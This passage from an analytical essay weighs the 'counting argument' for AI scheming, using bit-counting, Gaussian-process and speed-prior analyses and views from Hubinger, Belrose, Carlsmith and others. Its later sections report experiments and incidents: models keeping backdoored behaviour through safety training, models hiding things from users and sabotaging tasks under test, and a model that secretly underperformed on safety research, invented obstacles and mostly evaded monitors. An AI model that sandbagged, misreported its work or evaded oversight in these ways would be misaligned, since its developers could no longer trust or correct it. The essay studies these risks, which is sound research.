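He is right that fixing the size doesn't remove the effect, since every program in the line example had the same length. But fixing the size doesn't produce the right weighting either. For example, random networks rarely compute parity, even though the program for it is very short.

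Belrose also doubted that there is any determinate fact about which algorithm a network runs. The tiny XOR network with 85 equally good circuits supports this doubt. If a network matches both an honest algorithm and a scheming one, nobody can say whether to count it as honest or scheming. Counting weight settings avoids this problem, because each setting is a definite object and we can classify it by what the network would do with those weights, including in situations where it could seize power.

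Hubinger said that he would be happy to count settings of the weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it properly. Turner agreed. Belrose accepted a version that weights each setting by its probability under random initialization, but wouldn't call it a counting argument because it no longer treats all outcomes as equally likely.

### When the number of goals cancels out

The program version still shows which quantity a network version would need. Suppose all the models have the same world model and planner. An honest model needs 15 more bits to pick out the intended goal. A schemer can have any of 2^20 goals (about a million), each of which takes 20 bits to name. It also needs m bits of scheming machinery, meaning whatever it needs beyond the honest model's machinery to pursue its goal over the long term and act during training as if it had the intended goal.

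First leave out the machinery. Any one schemer's description is five bits longer than the honest model's, so it gets 1/32 of the weight. But there are 2^20 schemers, and each gets a weight of 2^-20 for its goal. These weights add up to 1, compared with 2^-15 for the honest model, so the schemers together are 2^15, or 32,768, times as likely. The large number of goals has exactly cancelled the cost of naming one. If we put the machinery back in, the ratio is 2^(15 − m):

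| Bits of scheming machinery (m) | Odds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 in favour of a schemer |
| 15 | Even |
| 25 | 1,024 to 1 against a schemer |

More goals would make no difference. With 2^40 of them, each takes 40 bits to name, and their weights still add up to 1. If some names are shorter than others, the weights can't add up to more than 1, by Kraft's inequality, as long as no name is the beginning of another. So the variety of possible goals can at most cancel the effect of the extra bits needed to name one. One of the essay's readers made the same point with strings. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", but if random bits follow the shorter string, they will name some goal or other.

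The result therefore depends on whether m is more or less than 15, and I invented both numbers for the example.

 There are reasons to think that the real values are both small.

A capable model already has a concept of what its developers want, and a schemer needs that concept as much as an honest model does. Honesty therefore takes only the extra bits needed to point to that concept as the goal. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Numbering them takes 50 bits, so pointing to an average one takes at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest. At one weight per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights, and he concludes that schemers probably gain very little from having simpler goals.

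Under the Solomonoff prior, however, a program's probability is proportional to 2^-length, so saving 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. That effect would be overwhelming if training really followed this prior, but the saving is negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees up weights for other uses. The estimate can't be turned into a probability without knowing which prior applies.

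The machinery may also be small. The argument concerns powerful models that can already make long-term plans and predict what people expect of them, so those abilities don't count towards m. It includes only the link from a long-term goal to playing along, plus whatever the model needs to decide when to stop. Carlsmith thinks this could take extra weights, but nobody in the exchange estimated how many.

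For a network, the learning coefficient λ could replace these bit counts. If schemers and honest models fit n training examples equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, a Bayesian learner favours the kind with the lower coefficient by about n to 1, or a trillion to one with a trillion examples. Even a small difference would therefore be decisive, but neither side has measured the difference or shown which kind has the lower coefficient. Measuring it would require a schemer and an honest model with the same design and equal performance, and a way to find the region of weight space that belongs to each.

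### The Gaussian process both sides accept

Belrose suggested a prior that theorists can already calculate, the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks with random weights. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Belrose had not seen anyone else make the argument and challenged him to do so.

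A small example shows what such an argument would involve. Suppose a positive output means that the model cooperates and a negative one means that it defects. One input is an ordinary training situation, and the other is a rare chance to escape. Over many random settings of the weights, the output on each input follows a bell curve, which we can scale to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network's design determines the correlation ρ between the two outputs. If we keep only the settings that give +1 in training, the output on the other input follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The chance of defection is then:

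| Correlation between the two situations | Chance of a negative output |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 1 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 28% |

The prior makes defection very unlikely if the two situations look nearly the same to the network, and fairly likely if they don't. This makes one of Belrose and Pope's arguments precise. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

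But language models often respond to subtle signs. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, can reverse the right answer. Training teaches a network which small differences matter, so a trained network may represent two situations very differently even if it represented them similarly at random initialization. The Gaussian process leaves this out because its measure of similarity is fixed. Belrose proposed adding the tangent kernel and corrections for finite width. These would make the model more realistic, but the fixed tangent kernel describes the lazy regime, and practical networks mostly operate outside it.

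The example also counts any negative output as defection, including a random error. A schemer defects because it has a plan, and nothing in a Gaussian process corresponds to a plan. So although the prior both sides accept is closer to real networks than Turing machines are, it can't yet distinguish a schemer from a model that makes mistakes in unusual situations.

### Running time and the smallest circuit

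The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize programs for taking longer to run, so it doesn't count the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Hubinger accepts that this reasoning puts schemers at a disadvantage. A model that wants gold coins in the distant future has to work out that it should satisfy its trainers now, while an honest model can start on the task at once. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to keep checking whether it can escape without falling into a trap, and that some schemers would also have to sabotage their work and hide the sabotage. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal.

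A speed prior penalizes running time, and the result depends on how large the penalty is. In one common version, doubling the running time halves a program's weight, the same penalty as one extra bit of length. A schemer that ran 10% longer would lose only 0.14 bits, far less than the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate. If the penalty were one bit for each extra step, even a short piece of scheming would be heavily penalized.

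Hubinger doubts that developers could make much use of a speed prior, because he thinks it would produce models that generalise badly. His evidence is double descent, in which the smallest model that can just fit the data does worst on new examples. This is weak evidence about speed, because it concerns the size of a model rather than the running time of its algorithm. Belkin and colleagues' explanation of this peak in error also doesn't involve running time.

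In an ordinary transformer, each forward pass takes the same number of steps whether the model schemes or not. The extra reasoning needed for scheming has to fit into the available layers, where it may displace useful computation. A reasoning model can take more steps by writing more text, but then scheming uses up tokens and may leave a record that a monitor can read. Hubinger suggests that rewarding short reasoning could discourage deception on easy questions, but he expects this to work less well on hard ones, where the model needs a lot of complex reasoning anyway.

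A related debate is whether the smallest Boolean circuit that performs well in training could be a schemer. According to one argument, it could not, because part of a schemer's circuit works out that it should play along, and the rest does the task. Someone could remove the first part and leave the second permanently switched on. The new circuit would be smaller and would give the same answers in training, so the schemer's circuit was not the smallest.

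This assumes that the second part can work without the first. If a schemer finds out what its trainers want as a step in its own plan, removing the plan also removes that knowledge, and an honest circuit would need another way to get it. If the schemer's goal and plan take 50 gates and the honest replacement takes 60, the smallest circuit is a schemer. Hubinger once hoped that a preference for small circuits would rule out deception, but he no longer thinks it does. Belrose thinks Hubinger's current view is very likely wrong. The answer depends on the same comparison as before, in gates instead of bits, and neither of them has measured it. Even if they settled the dispute, we wouldn't know what training produces, because gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest circuit.

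### Which assumptions matter

The program version of the counting argument makes five assumptions that don't hold in real training, and they don't all matter equally:

| Assumption | What real training has instead | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can be any length | A fixed number of weights and layers | Yes, if the scheming machinery fits, because the count also works for programs of a fixed size |
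| A program of L bits has weight 2^-L | A random distribution over weights, which favours functions that many settings compute | Unknown, because the odds depend on a quantity that nobody has measured |
| The search compares all programs at once | Small downhill steps from one starting point | No, unless a separate argument shows that training can reach a schemer |
| The goal is separate from the rest of the model | Often overlapping heuristics, sometimes with explicit plans in the text | The count of goals fails, but scheming remains possible |
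| Running time doesn't matter | A fixed number of steps per pass, and a cost for each extra token | Weaker, by an amount that depends on how much extra reasoning scheming takes |

Hubinger has a separate argument about the path that training takes. Early on, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. Once the model understands how training works, gradient descent could improve its behaviour either by replacing these substitutes with an accurate pointer to the intended goal or by extending them into the long term, so that a model that liked gold coins now wants them forever. The second change would give the model a reason to do whatever its trainers want, and Hubinger thinks it is the shorter route.

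Carlsmith finds the argument worrying but sees two difficulties with it. First, gradient descent changes a model gradually, and making its goals slightly more long-term may not improve its performance until it starts behaving well as a means to those goals. Second, training on short tasks will already have fitted the model's heuristics to those tasks. Correcting them slightly may be easier than redirecting them all towards a distant goal and building the reasoning that good behaviour serves that goal. The number of possible goals matters in this version of the argument only because a larger number makes it more likely that one of them is close to the model's current goal.

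The counting argument can put a million different goals into the same machine because it assumes that the goal is separate from the rest of the machine. Belrose and Pope argue that such a design is inefficient, because the model would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needed it. They also give an example in which an internal objective doesn't become the goal of the whole system. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one that tells staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. That would exploit a flaw in the classifier, but the system wouldn't be plotting to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

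The example shows that searching harder for a high score needn't produce scheming. It is less informative about models that do their own planning and know they are in training. Othello-GPT and the language models that add numbers also aren't neatly divided into parts, which supports Belrose and Pope's view of how networks are designed. But people probably have no separate part for goals either, and politicians and job applicants still misrepresent their motives. Without such a part, we can't multiply the number of schemers by the number of goals, but a model could still learn to scheme.

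### What misbehaviour in recent models adds

Observing trained models could make some of this theory unnecessary. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, then gave them safety training. The bad behaviour persisted in the larger models, including those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger considered this the strongest evidence then available that training won't simply remove deceptive reasoning. Turner objected that the team had trained the deception directly, so it might be harder or easier to remove than deception a model had worked out from its own goals. The experiments bear on whether scheming would last once it existed, but not on how likely it is to arise.

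In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested models in situations designed to elicit covert behaviour, such as hiding things from users or sabotaging a task. OpenAI's o3 behaved this way about 13% of the time, though nobody had deliberately trained it to. Training against this behaviour reduced the rate to 0.4%, but part of the drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

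In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI said its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it found that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

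OpenAI's report is strong evidence that a frontier model, Astra, can hide poor work from its developers, an ability a schemer would need. But Astra's behavior was not much like the scheming that the counting argument predicts. A schemer does well in training to gain power, whereas Astra did badly on certain tasks, and OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

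The content of the goal doesn't fit the counting argument either. Carlsmith notes that if training picked the simplest long-term goal from an enormous range, it might produce a model whose goal was to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Ethical objections to risky research are much closer to the values that developers try to teach.

OpenAI found essentially no gap between the two kinds of task in its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning. The number of possible goals was the same throughout, so it can't explain the change by itself. A defender of the counting argument could say that only Astra was capable enough to act on such a goal, but that explanation would depend on Astra's abilities and training. OpenAI says it did not find the exact cause.

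OpenAI's findings don't support Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% either. Belrose and Pope expect models to behave as their training data illustrate, and they describe deep learning as strongly biased towards the generalisation people want. But OpenAI didn't want its models to secretly do worse work, even on tasks where it thinks they should have refused. The behaviour it reported doesn't refute the estimate, because it wasn't scheming in the full sense, but it is a reason to be less confident that undisclosed aims will be so rare.

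A direct test of the counting argument would compare many capable models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If the variety of possible goals determines the outcome, the goals of the models that scheme should differ widely and be mostly unrelated to their training. If the data and rewards matter more, the same few goals should recur across models.
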